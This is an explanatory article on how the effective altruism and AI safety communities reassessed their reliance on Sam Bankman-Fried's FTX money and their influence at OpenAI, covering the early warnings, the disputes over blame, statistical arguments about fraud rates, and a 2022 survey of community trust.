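# How the AI safety community reassessed its past after the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

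## The community and its view of itself before November 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It grew up around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord asked people to pledge a share of their income to the most effective charities they could find. The movement focused first on poverty and disease. Over the next decade, much of it adopted longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists therefore worry greatly about events that could cut the future short, and by 2022 engineered pandemics and advanced AI were among the movement's top priorities.

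The rationalist community took up AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing disaster, before the overlapping effective altruism (EA) community did. It formed around the website LessWrong and focused on clear reasoning and risks from AI. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued since the early 2000s that a machine more intelligent than its makers might kill them, and he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem. Both communities argue publicly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where readers' votes give each post a score called karma. Funders, researchers and students answer one another in the comments, often under pseudonyms.

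A few organisations connected these communities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran conferences and supported local groups, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. Both were legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American. Lightcone ran LessWrong and a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Some members of these communities worked at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Fortune (2022) found adherents of effective altruism among researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as well as at MIRI.

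People who worked on AI safety often got their salary, office, colleagues and friends from the same small community. ConcernedEAs, a group of pseudonymous critics inside the effective altruism movement, wrote in early 2023 that Open Philanthropy and, until its fall, FTX had held "an almost hegemonic funding role" in many areas of existential risk reduction. They added that such work is often very hard to fund elsewhere.

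### Two donors

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It mainly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) put the couple's potential giving two years earlier at $14 billion. He put the fortune of the second major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion, but warned that crypto assets are volatile and hard to value.

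Bankman-Fried came out of the EA movement. EA had long promoted earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill gave a talk on the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student there. Bankman-Fried became a trader, started the trading firm Alameda Research, and then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He said he meant to give away essentially all of the proceeds.

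Much of that giving went through the FTX Future Fund, which opened on 28 February 2022. In its launch post, the fund promised at least $100 million in grants that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Nick Beckstead ran it, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill on the team. Bankman-Fried and three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, contributed to the fund.

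The fund was designed to move fast. It gave more than a hundred "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically reviewed their proposals within 72 hours, looking mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest. A three-week open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69. By the middle of the year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only about $20 million. Projects to build up effective altruism received $34 million, more than any other area.

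By 1 September the total had reached $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), an account by Fortune's AI editor. Some of the largest sums went to organisations close to the fund. CEA received $13.9 million, and $15 million went to Longview, a philanthropic adviser and grantmaker whose own advisers included both MacAskill and Beckstead. MacAskill guessed that the fund, then less than a year old, might end the year at $300 million, which he thought could be about 30 per cent of the movement's giving in 2022.

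Bankman-Fried's largest commitment to AI was an investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it raised $580 million in its second large funding round. It named Bankman-Fried as the round's leader and listed Ellison, Singh and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the other investors. Fortune (2023) reported that FTX contributed $500 million. That was about 25 times what the Future Fund had spent on AI by mid-2022. Blockworks, a crypto news site, later described the holding as an 8 per cent stake bought in 2021, though SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the announcement to 29 April 2022.

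Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and the EA Forum's entry on the company lists Moskovitz among the investors. The movement's largest donors thus owned shares in a frontier lab while funding much of the outside research on the dangers of such labs.

### The seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy had also sought influence through a grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million in general support, payable at $10 million a year for three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

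OpenAI could have managed without the money, since its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. Many in the community believed that somebody was going to build very powerful AI, so it was better to have people who took the danger seriously involved, whether on the board, on the research staff, or among the founders of a rival company. This theory assumed that these insiders would keep their views once they had a stake in the lab's success, and that they could make those views prevail when it mattered. Neither assumption had been seriously tested by early 2022. After 2023, many in the community came to judge the grant far more harshly.

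Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year, and Tasha McCauley, who also had ties to effective altruism, had been a director since 2018. OpenAI had set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, so the non-profit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive.

### "Judicious ambition"

MacAskill's May 2022 post on the funding situation is the best single record of how the movement's leaders saw their position. He began with the first office CEA rented, in 2013, a poorly lit basement room under an Oxford estate agent's. About a dozen people worked there on starting salaries of £15,000, with a daily lunch of baguettes and plain hummus. One early donor who saw the room asked, "Is this legal?" Nine years later, MacAskill thought the movement would have to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend the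 return on its potential funds.

MacAskill recommended an attitude of "judicious ambition". The movement could fail by commission, if it funded harmful projects or spoiled its own culture, or by omission, if it thought too small and left the money idle. He thought omission was more likely, partly because people get blamed for their mistakes but rarely for failing to found an organisation. He also pointed to the return on past spending. By his count, the movement had raised more than $30 billion at a cost of about $200 million, a ratio of 150 to 1. A $200 student retreat would pay for itself if it had better than a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring someone to earn and give away $100 million. Critics had once called Ord's estimate of $70,000 for the value of a single giving pledge too optimistic. MacAskill now put the value at $2 million, by spreading Bankman-Fried's fortune over about 7,000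 pledgers.

All three calculations depend on Bankman-Fried, whose estimated wealth made up most of the $30 billion and existed on paper. MacAskill saw part of the problem. He noted that the ratio might drop without a success on the scale of FTX, though he thought it should still be well above 10 to 1. He also allowed that funding could fall sharply over five years, "especially if FTX crashes", but he meant a fall in the value of an asset. He discussed five ways new money might do harm: extravagance, poorer thinking, resentment among rejected applicants, weak projects that never close, and projects that backfire. None of these covers how a donor made the money. He wrote that the community was managing the risk of projects backfiring pretty well and that its members tended, if anything, to be too cautious.

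Bankman-Fried's modest personal style helped him seem sincere, even as a billionaire, in a movement that had treated frugality as a sign of sincerity. MacAskill praised him for being a vegan who drove a Corolla. Until November 2022, 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career.

### Warnings

Many people were uneasy about the money and said so on the EA Forum. In April 2022, *The vultures are circling* (CitizenTen, 2022), a post by a newcomer, described the funding situation as insane. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants, and had heard of online groups that traded tips for gaming the application process. The argument was a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working once people aim at it. If saying the right words about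 AI or community building brings in money, more applicants will learn to say them. CitizenTen nonetheless opposed stricter grantmaking, tests of loyalty to EA, and any retreat from funding the young, and conceded that "this problem has yet to become an actual problem". Commenters objected to the alarmist tone and asked for evidence, which CitizenTen said consisted of hearsay, anecdotes and conversations.

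George Rosenfield made a more careful case the same month in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, which the Longterm Wiki lists among the highly upvoted posts of the period. Rosenfield wrote that paid flights and all-expenses retreats looked self-serving to outsiders and made it harder for the people who enjoyed them to think clearly. A student whose EA group pays for travel, meals and working hours has little reason to examine longtermism closely and even less reason to walk away. He too thought the spending was probably good overall. One commenter made the opposite point about appearances, saying they had doubted that EAs took their ideals seriously when the community was frugal, because EAs were passing up spending that their own cost-benefit reasoning supported.

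By May the worry had shifted to outright opportunists. *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics* argued that the biggest risk was grift, and one commenter thought that even this understated the danger. The commenter argued that grifters waste their own share of the money and also gain from confusion about who is doing real work, so a community in which half the members were grifters might get almost nothing done.

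The community heard these criticisms of its spending and did not punish them. MacAskill was partly replying to the critics, and he conceded that a reputation for extravagance could seriously damage the movement. On the EA Forum's list of posts from that May, Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* ranks above MacAskill's own post, with 590 points to 568. However, the critics that spring mostly feared the effect of easy money on its recipients, and few asked about the donors.

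In 2022 the effective altruism movement held a contest for criticism of itself. According to a later summary by ConcernedEAs, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, one of the entries, argued that the movement had a blind spot about financial conflicts of interest and pointed to the political and ethical risks of taking money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career, and the entry did not win a prize. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave several reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried in particular, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

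How much the judges missed is debatable. One reader of ConcernedEAs' post thought the entry would have had more effect if it had said less about conflicts of interest in general and more plainly that crypto was bad. Another replied that it had said exactly that. Neither reader claimed that the author had foreseen the theft of customers' deposits. But the entry identified a question that the movement was badly placed to ask, because so many of the people who might have asked it hoped for a grant.

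Grounds for concern were available before November 2022. Former colleagues had complained about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda as early as 2018. Ben Delo, a founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX and a donor to EA causes, was indicted in the US in October 2020 over missing safeguards against money laundering and pleaded guilty in 2022. Kahn reports that CEA's filings with the British charity regulator already listed the loss of major donors and serious damage to its reputation as risks. At least two prospective recipients outside the movement's core turned the Future Fund down. The trustees of Our World in Data, a research site, refused the fund's offer of $7.5 million after due diligence, and MITRE, an American research organisation, also decided against a grant. Their refusals show that ordinary checks on a donor could lead an organisation to decline money, although according to Financial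 Advisor neither would specify the red flags that had deterred it.

### The two crises in dates

**FTX**

- **2 November 2022:** The news site CoinDesk reports that much of Alameda's balance sheet consists of a token that FTX itself issued.
- **6 to 8 November:** The rival exchange Binance announces that it will sell its holding of the token. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and FTX halts withdrawals.
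- **10 November:** The Future Fund's team resigns in an open letter, which Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, quotes. They expect that the fund will be unable to honour many of its grants. Some $90 million in promised money never arrives, by Financial Advisor's figure.
- **11 November:** FTX, Alameda and dozens of affiliates file for bankruptcy in Delaware. Fortune (2022) reports doubts even about grants already paid, because of the risk of clawback, the recovery by a bankrupt company's estate of money it paid out before it failed.
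- **2 November 2023:** A New York jury convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 he receives the 25-year prison term that, as Fortune (2024) reports, he is now serving.

**OpenAI**

- **17 November 2023:** The board, with Toner and McCauley among its members, dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **20 November:** Most of OpenAI's employees threaten to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, unless the board reinstates him and resigns.
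- **21 November:** OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman's return. Toner and McCauley give up their seats.

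## First explanations of the FTX collapse and the dispute over responsibility

FTX held money and crypto tokens for its customers, while Alameda traded on its own account. Bankman-Fried controlled both firms, and FTX let Alameda use customers' deposits to repay lenders, make investments and cover losses. Unlike a bank, an exchange is not supposed to lend out what it holds for customers, so FTX should have been able to pay everyone who asked for their money in November 2022. It could not, and more than a million people lost money, according to MacAskill's interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024). Verdict's *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023), a legal commentary from the week after Bankman-Fried's conviction, says the government accused him of misconduct mainly in two ways,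 by diverting customers' assets to Alameda and by making false statements about FTX's size, stability and value. Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him.

### Philosophy, governance or plain crime

People outside FTX knew little of this when they began to explain the collapse. On 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted *We must be very clear* (evhub, 2022). He urged everyone in the movement with a public platform to say that they did not support fraud in the service of effective altruism. Hubinger called himself about as hardcore a total utilitarian as it is possible to be. Total utilitarians rank actions only by the total wellbeing they produce, so he had to show that utilitarian reasoning itself rules out fraud.

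Hubinger argued that human minds are "corrupted hardware" and that people easily convince themselves that seizing money or power serves everyone, so anyone who concludes that a fraud would do good should distrust that conclusion. Even people who are sure of their own honesty face the unilateralist's curse. When many people separately judge a risky step and any one of them can take it, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overrates it. A credible promise never to commit fraud also makes other people willing to cooperate, and anyone who allows exceptions loses that benefit. He added that if FTX had committed fraud, the damage would probably outweigh all the money it had given away.

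One reader found these arguments strong but doubted that they could outweigh any amount of money, however large, since "a few billion is quite a lot". Lukas Gloor replied that they did not need to, because someone deciding whether to commit to honesty only has to ask whether the commitment does better on average across the situations they expect to face. Another commenter pointed out that Bankman-Fried could have taken large risks within the law, so he was never choosing between an illegal billion and nothing.

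In 2024, the commenter Jason pointed out a gap in this reasoning under a forum post by the podcast's host, spencerg (2024), *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster*. Suppose an exchange secretly invests 40 per cent of its customers' assets in stocks and bonds. If those investments lose a quarter to a half of their value, the exchange still holds 80 to 90 per cent of what it owes, so it fails only if nearly all its customers want their money back during a crash. An amoral person who calculated correctly might therefore choose a safer fraud over no fraud. Jason concluded that honesty has to rest on side constraints, which are rules that a person does not break even to get better results. Hubinger's argument is strong against fraud on the scale of FTX, but it is weaker as a safeguard against someone who trusts their own estimates.

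MacAskill offered a similar diagnosis in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), first posted on Twitter. He thought FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customer deposits to bail out Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and Bankman-Fried must have thought he was above the integrity and respect for common-sense morality that the movement had urged for years. This became known as the naive-consequentialism explanation, which holds that Bankman-Fried broke ordinary moral rules because a crude estimate of the consequences seemed to favour it. MacAskill also admitted that he had probably been wrong to consider worries about the misuse of EA ideas speculative and unlikely.

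The first commenters instead asked what checks he had made before becoming an adviser to the Future Fund, and whether he had known about the 2018 dispute at Alameda. These questions grew into a demand for an investigation. Jason thought condemnation "a rather low bar" and asked whether grantees ought to return the money. Paul Christiano announced that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, would return its $1.25 million grant, and it paid the bankruptcy estate in November 2023. Christiano said the decision was easy for an organisation that had spent little of its grant and had other supporters, but harder for groups that had already spent theirs.

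James Fodor blamed institutions. In *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem* (2022), he denied that the collapse was a one-off or "black swan" event and described it as part of a pattern of failures and oversights going back to the movement's beginning. He thought the community had done badly at fostering norms of transparency. FTX itself was clearly badly governed. MacAskill later wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that the company had no functional board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. But Fodor's argument was about the wider movement, and he said he had no inside knowledge of the organisations he discussed. Poor governance in EA charities could explain why they relied so heavily on Bankman-Fried, but it does little to explain why he took his customers' money.

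The simplest explanation is that FTX collapsed because of ordinary theft, without any appeal to philosophy or the movement's institutions. John Ray III, who ran FTX after its collapse, called what had happened "old-fashioned embezzlement", according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an essay from the economics blog EconLog. On this view, the movement was another victim. A commenter with 20 years' experience in a multinational company later urged effective altruists to say this in all their public statements, separating EA from Bankman-Fried and grouping it with the investors he had defrauded. Another commenter replied that outsiders would not believe it from people with such an obvious interest in saying it.

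Bankman-Fried also had three accomplices, which makes it harder to explain the fraud as the work of a lone criminal. Any movement can fail to notice one criminal, but more explanation is needed when several colleagues who shared its ideals join in the same crime. MacAskill had heard misgivings about Bankman-Fried but none about the other three, and everyone who spoke to him about Singh described a kind, thoughtful and honest man.

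### The warning against overcorrection

Within days, some members thought the community's self-criticism was an overcorrection, as the pseudonymous author burner argued in *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* (2022). One commenter there, who had followed crypto news closely for a couple of years, said the consensus had been that FTX was a serious and respectable business, vetted by many of the industry's most prominent investors. The commenter was about 70 per cent confident that they would have known of any red flags commonly discussed in the industry.

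Other people had heard worse about Bankman-Fried. Under MacAskill's statement, someone quoted a message that a friend who traded crypto had written that August. The friend said Bankman-Fried came across as "a bit evil while trying to portray the good guy front", and that FTX and Alameda were barely separate. His suspicions did not convince him that FTX was a fraud, and he kept trading there and lost most of his savings. In March 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions and scores them for accuracy, put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3 per cent.

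In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned against overcorrection by imagining a Moon mission that killed its crew, partly because the engineer Wernher von Braun had secretly used a cheaper material to hide a budget overrun. He argued that people could learn a lot from such a disaster about oxygen tanks, inspections, von Braun and NASA's safety culture. But they would be wrong to conclude that the attempt to reach the Moon was doomed from the start, or that the engineers' calculations were worthless.

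*Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022), a satire on the EA Forum, mocked the search for ideas to blame. It blamed the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik, whose books Ellison had praised, because Novik told readers to do the right thing and Ellison presumably thought she was doing it. The satire works against anyone who treats influence as guilt, but the more careful critics of the movement relied on more direct links than Novik's, such as helping to staff Alameda, advising Bankman-Fried on his career and taking grants from his companies.

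### The causal case and the replies to it

Courts deal with individual guilt, but *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute* (2024), a review on the EA Forum, argued that the movement's indirect moral responsibility was a separate question that no regulator or lawsuit would answer. Ryan Carey, who had been around the community for 15 years, had already tried to answer it in an essay that he largely drafted in February 2023 and posted that September. He wrote that EA had contributed to a vast financial fraud through people, resources, publicity and ideology, and that its members now had to weigh about $10 billion of stolen money against the good they had done. He also used this argument to propose that people promote AI safety directly rather than through EA.

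Explanations of the collapse start with earning to give. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's account in Vox, in which Bankman-Fried told MacAskill over lunch that he wanted to devote his career to animal welfare, and MacAskill persuaded him to earn to give instead. MacAskill's recollection differs a little. He remembers a student whose parents had raised him as a consequentialist, who had already discussed earning to give on a forum for utilitarians, and who was weighing it against politics and journalism. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street.

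A commenter on Carey's essay doubted that the lunch made much difference. The commenter thought someone like Bankman-Fried would have gone into finance anyway, seen the same chance to found a crypto exchange and faced the same temptation to save it by fraud. Contact with EA, the commenter added, might even have made fraud less likely. This can't be tested, but it assumes that a young man who took moral arguments unusually seriously would have made the same choices without hearing this one. MacAskill does not go that far. In 2024 he wrote that he was horrified to have been Bankman-Fried's entry point into the movement.

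The case also rests on staff and reputation. Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay came from CEA, and Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American charity until 2019. Carey described the later fraud as the work of "a mostly-EA group". The movement also helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. MacAskill conceded in his statement that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and said that if that goodwill had laundered fraud, he was ashamed.

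Defenders answered that most of the staff knew nothing of the fraud. Mac Aulay and others left in early 2018 after a dispute with Bankman-Fried, and FTX employees quite close to the inner circle kept large sums of their own money on the exchange. The venture capital firm Sequoia and the asset manager BlackRock had also invested in FTX, which probably did more for its reputation with customers than a philosopher's praise did. This is a good defence of the employees but a weaker one on recruitment, because people who trusted Bankman-Fried as a fellow altruist had less reason to ask who controlled the money. Carey thought the movement "trusted Sam too much because he was 'one of us'".

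Finally, Carey charged that the movement tolerated reckless risk-taking. He grouped several common attitudes under the name "risky beneficentrism": a high appetite for risk, attention to the scale of benefits, readiness to act alone, permission to break social norms, and neglect of indirect effects. Outsiders might have seen warning signs in a gambling-like business in the Bahamas with lax governance, but to people who shared these attitudes it looked like a bold and unconventional way to do good.

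People who spend money on themselves have reason to play safe, because they get less from each extra million. A donor who thinks the tenth billion saves nearly as many lives as the first may accept more risk, because only the average result then matters. Bankman-Fried publicly applied this reasoning to extreme bets. A commenter on spencerg's post recalled him saying he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49 per cent chance of ending it. One such bet raises expected happiness by 2 per cent. Ten in a row raise it by about 22 per cent but leave the world only about one chance in 840 of surviving.

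The movement's leaders could point to plenty of advice against this sort of thinking. MacAskill's statement cited passages from his own book and Ord's, an essay by Karnofsky on the perils of maximisation, and CEA's guiding principles, which include integrity. Carey granted that EA documents were meant to discourage risky behaviour but thought this had proved harder than expected. The documents show that the leaders disapproved of breaking moral rules for the greater good, but not that anybody treated Bankman-Fried's open willingness to make potentially ruinous bets as a reason to keep a distance. MacAskill recalled in 2024 that he had been excited by Bankman-Fried despite having reservations, especially about his overconfidence.

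A self-described crypto insider, commenting on evhub's post, alleged that FTX and Alameda had repeatedly promoted nearly worthless tokens. The companies allegedly released about 2 per cent of a token to the public, pushed up the price with publicity, and left buyers with losses of 95 to 99 per cent once early investors could sell the rest. When others asked for proof, the commenter named several tokens, and a second person from the industry agreed that the companies' promotion of one of them could not have been good-faith investing. Another commenter, David Mathers, argued that nobody could be blamed for having associated with an ordinarily ethical trader who later stole in a panic, but that if Alameda's normal business was already predatory, ordinary checks might have kept the movement away, whether or not they would have revealed the theft.

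The main rival to Carey's account came from a commenter on his essay, who thought that effective altruists "got used". The commenter compared them to someone who lends out a car that the borrower then uses as the getaway car for a robbery. The lender has contributed to the crime, but their fault is poor judgement of character. The commenter thought that the movement should feel more embarrassed than guilty, and that people who had merely accepted Future Fund grants were close to blameless.

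A reply in the same thread extended the analogy, arguing that you would still be mainly a dupe even if the robber could have fooled no one else in town and so could not have committed the robbery without you. Carey could therefore be right about much of what caused the collapse without being right about who was to blame. Another participant agreed that effective altruists were mostly victims but thought they had been negligent in how they promoted Bankman-Fried. Others thought this charge relied on hindsight, since it was unclear what someone who had heard some unflattering gossip about him should have done.

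The thread also showed that the answer depends on why the question is asked. Someone judging ordinary members' past conduct can reasonably say that Bankman-Fried used them, but someone deciding whether the movement should grow needs to know whether it would produce more people like him.

### Counting frauds

Carey thought that question could be answered with numbers. There are about 10,000 effective altruists among roughly 10 billion people, or one in a million, and FTX made up about a tenth of history's worst frauds, measured by money. The movement's share of fraud was therefore about 100,000 times its share of humanity. Carey added that the ratio would be 10 million to 1 for an early cohort of the movement, which implies a group of about 100 people.

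A commenter replied that such an extreme conclusion should cast doubt on the reasoning. Most of the ratio comes from the size of one fraud, which depends heavily on things like the state of the crypto market that have nothing to do with how a community shapes its members' characters. Carey's method gives one $10 billion fraud the same weight as a thousand $10 million frauds. The commenter proposed instead counting people able and willing to run a company-level fraud, and guessed that the world produces at least a dozen such people a year in finance alone.

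The comparison with all of humanity is also unfair, because most people never get the chance to defraud a million customers. Carey offered a better one in an April 2024 comment on *Personal reflections on FTX*, estimating that effective altruists account for less than 0.1 per cent of the world's start-ups, and perhaps 0.01 per cent. A dozen fraudsters a year makes 120 in ten years. If effective altruists commit such frauds at the same rate as other founders, the expected number of effective altruists among those 120 is between 0.012 and 0.12, compared with one observed.

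| | Carey's ratio by money | Count of fraudsters, EA at 0.1% of start-ups | Count of fraudsters, EA at 0.01% of start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA's share of the comparison group | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cases in ten years | not applicable | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Observed relative to expected | about 100,000 times | about 8 times | about 83 times |
| Chance of at least one case by luck | not applicable | about 11% | about 1.2% |

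The excess falls from 100,000 times to between 8 and 83 times, which is still an excess, so Carey could reasonably find mere bad luck unconvincing. But this estimate rests on two guesses and one event. If the world produces 50 such fraudsters a year instead of 12, the chance of at least one effective altruist among them in a decade rises to between about 5 and 39 per cent. A single case is also weak evidence of the underlying rate, since the usual 95 per cent bounds range from one case in 400 years to more than five in a decade.

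Critics also chose the comparison group after they knew the result, which biases the comparison. If Bankman-Fried had been a devoted member of some other group, people would have asked about that group instead, and nobody would have calculated the movement's share of start-ups. If 50 communities each had an expected 0.12 large frauds per decade, five or six of them would have at least one in a decade by luck alone, and each of those could afterwards look especially prone to fraud. To test the suspicion properly, somebody would have to choose the community, the kind of crime and the period in advance, and then wait for new cases.

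Carey also mentioned other crypto-related crimes in and around the community. Adding them would be fair only if the worldwide count were expanded to include crimes of the same kind. Comparing effective altruists with crypto founders alone might seem even fairer, since fraud is probably more common in poorly regulated industries. That would show whether effective altruists in crypto are less honest than their competitors, but it would leave out the charge that earning to give helped send them into crypto. The count therefore gives a modest reason to suspect a raised risk, but it doesn't show whether ideology, recruitment or the choice of industry raised it. The evidence about Bankman-Fried himself matters more for that question.

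### Bankman-Fried's motives after the trial

MacAskill returned to the subject in April 2024, after Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentencing. He told Clearer Thinking that when FTX collapsed, he had feared that a spreadsheet with a title like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud" would emerge at the trial. None did, and he now thought that the fraud was "not a carefully calculated plan". He relied heavily on *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that such criminals are usually neither bad apples nor careful calculators of costs and benefits. He says they often don't think of what they are doing as fraud, because the victims are distant, the harm comes later, and nobody around them objects.

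MacAskill gave two further reasons: the fraud was so obviously likely to do more harm than good that no sensible calculation could have recommended it, and white-collar criminals in general rarely calculate carefully. He accepted that Bankman-Fried's beliefs might have had less direct effects. People who feel that they have done good sometimes allow themselves to do wrong, and Bankman-Fried may have been careless about losses without ever working out the odds. MacAskill also thought that success had corrupted Bankman-Fried, as one gamble after another paid off.

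The argument from expected harm is weak, since a reckless person can miscalculate. Axios' *William MacAskill has re-entered the chat* (2024) contrasted the argument from Soltes with Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried had directed Alameda to take FTX customers' money well before crypto markets came under strain. That timing fits badly with the idea that people drifted into fraud during a crisis. Carey added that the other defendants had admitted knowing that what they did was wrong. This counts against the idea that they failed to recognise it as fraud, although it does not settle what Bankman-Fried himself believed.

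Carey agreed with MacAskill that a detailed calculation was unlikely, but he thought that Bankman-Fried's character explained more, and that his rejection of side constraints was "overwhelmingly" likely to have been a factor. He quoted a May 2012 discussion in which Bankman-Fried considered stealing money to put it to better use. Bankman-Fried decided against it because he might end up in jail, and added that people should ultimately be act utilitarians, who judge each action by its own consequences. He did think that theft was almost never justified in practice, but the reason he gave was the risk of jail, which deters only people who think they might be caught.

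Ellison's testimony in October 2023 supports Carey. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view, and that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, so she had some reason to shift blame onto him. But her account fits what he had written a decade earlier, before anyone had a motive to invent it.

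Soltes's book also gives MacAskill less support than he claimed. MacAskill had cited Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, as a fraudster whom people had admired and not considered a bad apple. A commenter quoted Soltes's portrait of Madoff, in which he telephoned to hear his son's obituary and then went straight back to discussing interest rates. David Althaus objected that MacAskill had set up a false choice, because failing to see that one's actions are wrong can itself be a sign of bad character, and people of bad character can hold sincere moral beliefs. Verdict likewise argued that Bankman-Fried could have been both an altruist and a crook.

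The trial thus gave little support to the version of naive consequentialism that many people had in mind in November 2022, in which Bankman-Fried calculated that theft would maximise the good and then stole. It gave more support to a looser version, in which his beliefs made lying, stealing and enormous risks easier to accept. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who wrote a textbook on utilitarianism with MacAskill, still thought it a mistake to blame moral confidence. He blamed Bankman-Fried's confidence in his own business judgement and his ability to handle risk. Wei Dai, a commenter in the same discussion, replied that the two kinds of confidence had amplified each other. In Wei Dai's view, utilitarian beliefs gave Bankman-Fried his huge ambitions and a justification for taking more risk than most people would, and they persuaded others to trust him. Without those beliefs, Bankman-Fried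 might never have been in a position to commit fraud on such a scale.

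## Lost trust and proposals for reform in 2023

Many of the leaders who had welcomed Bankman-Fried still held their positions at the end of 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs a regular survey of effective altruists, worked with CEA that December to find out how much trust those leaders had lost.

### The survey of December 2022

The 2022 EA Survey was already under way when FTX failed. Rethink Priorities added a section on the crisis and offered a separate link to people who had already finished. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, published in March 2023, reports 1,312 responses. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, 1,012 answered the new section, and another 300 responses came through the link.

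Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community on a ten-point scale, as well as how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median from 8 to 7. About 31 per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting staff of FTX and Alameda. Later posts reported these results less precisely, for example as a fall of "0.5-1 points".

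The crisis left 58 per cent of respondents concerned about central organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, and 48 per cent concerned about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25 per cent had new concerns about EA's principles. Most still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, though they trusted CEA the least of the three. While 39 per cent wanted the community to look very different as a result of the crisis, 42 per cent did not. Forty-seven per cent thought the community had responded well so far, and 21 per cent thought it had not.

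Rethink Priorities called the fall in satisfaction "significant, but small". Ben West, CEA's interim managing director, went further that June, writing in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* that the crash did not seem to have changed feelings about EA very much overall. Several readers thought he had badly misread the numbers. One pointed out that such satisfaction scores nearly always land between 7 and 9.5, so a drop of half a point covers about a fifth of the range people actually use. Carey put the fall at roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers usually treat as a small to medium effect. He also thought the survey understated the fall, because disaffected people had left and never filled it in.

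Rethink Priorities had allowed for this, but noted that angry people might also have been especially keen to answer. Its staff reported in the comments on *FTX Community Response Survey Results* that about 80 per cent of the people who reached the FTX section agreed to answer it, compared with 83 per cent who had agreed to answer optional questions before the crisis. This shows that few people skipped the section out of disgust, although the figures exclude those who never opened the survey. Carey's objection is nevertheless weaker for this survey than for later ones, because the survey closed on 1 January 2023, less than two months after the bankruptcy.

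Because the survey was early, respondents also had not yet heard much of the bad news. In the following months, people learned of an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of sexual misconduct by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a prominent figure in the movement, and reports emerged that leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried. One member wrote in March that the results would have been significantly worse if the survey had been run then.

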